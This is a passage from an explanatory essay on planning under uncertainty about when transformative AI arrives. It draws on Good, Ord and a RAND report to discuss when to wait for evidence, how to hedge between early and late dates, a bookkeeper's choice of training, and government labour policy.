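Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. In the earlier example, an independent trial in law and accounting raises the three-year chance from 26% to 37% if AI passes and lowers it to 13% if AI fails. The preparation that costs 1 is worthwhile whatever the result, and the one that costs 5 isn't worthwhile in either case, so there is no reason to wait for the trial.

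The result matters for a preparation that costs 2 and has a threshold of 20%. Preparing at once gains about 0.64 on average. Waiting a month for the result, and preparing only if AI passes, gains about 0.94, because it avoids the cost when AI fails. But if the result took a year, AI might arrive first, so the average gain from waiting would fall to about 0.59, and preparing at once would be slightly better.

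I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly speaking, new information has a positive value on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't always hold for people who use ranges of probability. Good's result also doesn't account for what can go wrong while someone waits for the information.

People can act on weaker evidence if they can easily undo the step. A firm can stop renting an AI system after a year, but it may not be able to rehire accountants it has dismissed. Delay can be just as hard to undo, since a government that acts four years late can't recover the lost time.

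### Planning for early and late dates

Ord advises against planning for a single date, even the most likely one. He thinks governments, universities and charities should put somewhat more effort into preparing for AI's early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He also thinks people who already work on making AI go well may be focusing too much on early arrival and neglecting later dates.

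Two choices that each seem risky alone can be safe together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A person who knows nothing about the coin might refuse either bet alone, but taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Preparing for both early and late AI can work the same way if the preparation that turns out to be needed gains more than the other loses.

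Planning for late dates includes starting projects that take years. Ord reckons that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Under the mixture, Question A has a 40% chance within five years, which would leave 60%. Even then, the book is better than a quick project if it would be worth at least 1.7 times as much without early AI. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early AI. By 2035 the leading AI companies, the politicians and public opinion may all be different, so Ord wants long projects to depend less on today's details.

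In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues urge planners to argue less about probabilities. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat early AGI the same way, as a scenario that is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. They also want planners to decide in advance what would make them reassess. For example, anyone who assumes that AGI is far off should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Neither had clearly happened by November 2026, when the best public models' time horizon was still shorter than a working week.

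They warn against tying such triggers to automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but policy hardly changed. A threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people dispute its meaning once AI crosses it.

Planners can't tell from scenarios alone how much to spend on precautions. As Sarma and colleagues admit, fear of being unprepared can justify almost any precaution, and money spent on a distant scenario isn't available for present problems. A probability limits how much is worth spending. If there is a 26% chance of losing 10, the expected loss is 2.6, so paying 5 to prevent it is too much. Planners therefore need at least rough probabilities like those Ord uses. Someone following Ord's advice can in turn use RAND's triggers to decide when to change the balance between early and late dates.

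### A worker choosing training

Suppose a bookkeeper can take a three-year accountancy qualification that costs $60,000 in fees and lost pay, then adds $15,000 a year to their income. A one-year course costs $10,000 and adds $8,000 a year. The table shows the bookkeeper's total gain from each option if employers stop wanting these skills in three years or in twenty-three years. The figures are illustrative and ignore interest.

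| | Demand ends after 3 years | Demand ends after 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year qualification | −$60,000 | +$240,000 |
| One-year course | +$6,000 | +$166,000 |

The long qualification is better on average if the chance that demand ends after three years is below about 53%. The mixture's 26% is for Question A, which isn't about accounting jobs, so it doesn't estimate that chance. But the bookkeeper doesn't need an exact figure, because the long qualification is better whether the chance is 10% or 45%.

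Some people should still choose the short course. Knight made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune at stake, which would include this one for a bookkeeper who could never recover from losing $60,000. A long qualification would be safer if it awarded a certificate each year, since a student who stopped early would still have a credential. One person can't divide a career between preparing for an early date and preparing for a late one, as a charity can divide its grants, but savings are useful at any date.

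The bookkeeper can also borrow RAND's idea of setting triggers. Before paying each year's fees, they could check how many newly qualified accountants local firms are hiring, and reconsider if the number has fallen by a third. An AI's record score on a mathematics test shouldn't change their plans by itself.

### A government planning for job loss

Governments can spread losses that would ruin one worker. Knight thought it better for a hundred people to lose $1,000 each than for one person to lose $100,000. Private insurers can spread losses from fires because few houses burn in the same year. If AI replaced accountants, it might replace most of them within a few years, and an insurer might not be able to pay them all, but a government can draw on taxes from the rest of the economy.

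Sarma and colleagues think governments can mostly wait for measurable job losses before they activate labour policies, but must build the means to respond beforehand. It takes years to pass the laws, set up retraining and make benefits portable between jobs. These systems would also help in an ordinary recession, so building them can be justified even if mass job loss is less likely. A permanent income for every office worker would cost far more and be hard to withdraw, so justifying it would take a much higher chance of mass job loss, or signs that it had begun. Retraining may fail if job losses are sudden and widespread, because there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

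Question B would be a poor trigger because the answer is "yes" only after hours have stayed at half their 2025 level for three years. A government could instead hold a review if employment of young people in the most exposed jobs falls by 10% relative to other jobs. That review would have been due in 2025, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% fall. They couldn't be sure how much of the fall AI had caused, so a review would have made more sense than automatic payments.

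Even a good trigger can come too late. If a benefits system takes four years to build and the first clear job losses come only two years before people need the system, the government has to start building two years before it has clear evidence, based only on a forecast.

### Convenient dates and endless waiting

Ord fears that people will pick a convenient date from a wide range. A minister might plan for 2050, for example, while a company that wants to cut staff might plan for 2028. Each can check for this mistake by asking what would happen if the other's date turned out to be right. The minister might have no benefits system ready in 2028, and the company might have dismissed people whose work AI still couldn't do.

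Other people accept the whole range and put off acting until they are certain. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, leaving time only for hurried, blunt responses. Waiting a month for a trial is different, because the forecaster knows when the result is due and what they will do if AI passes or fails.
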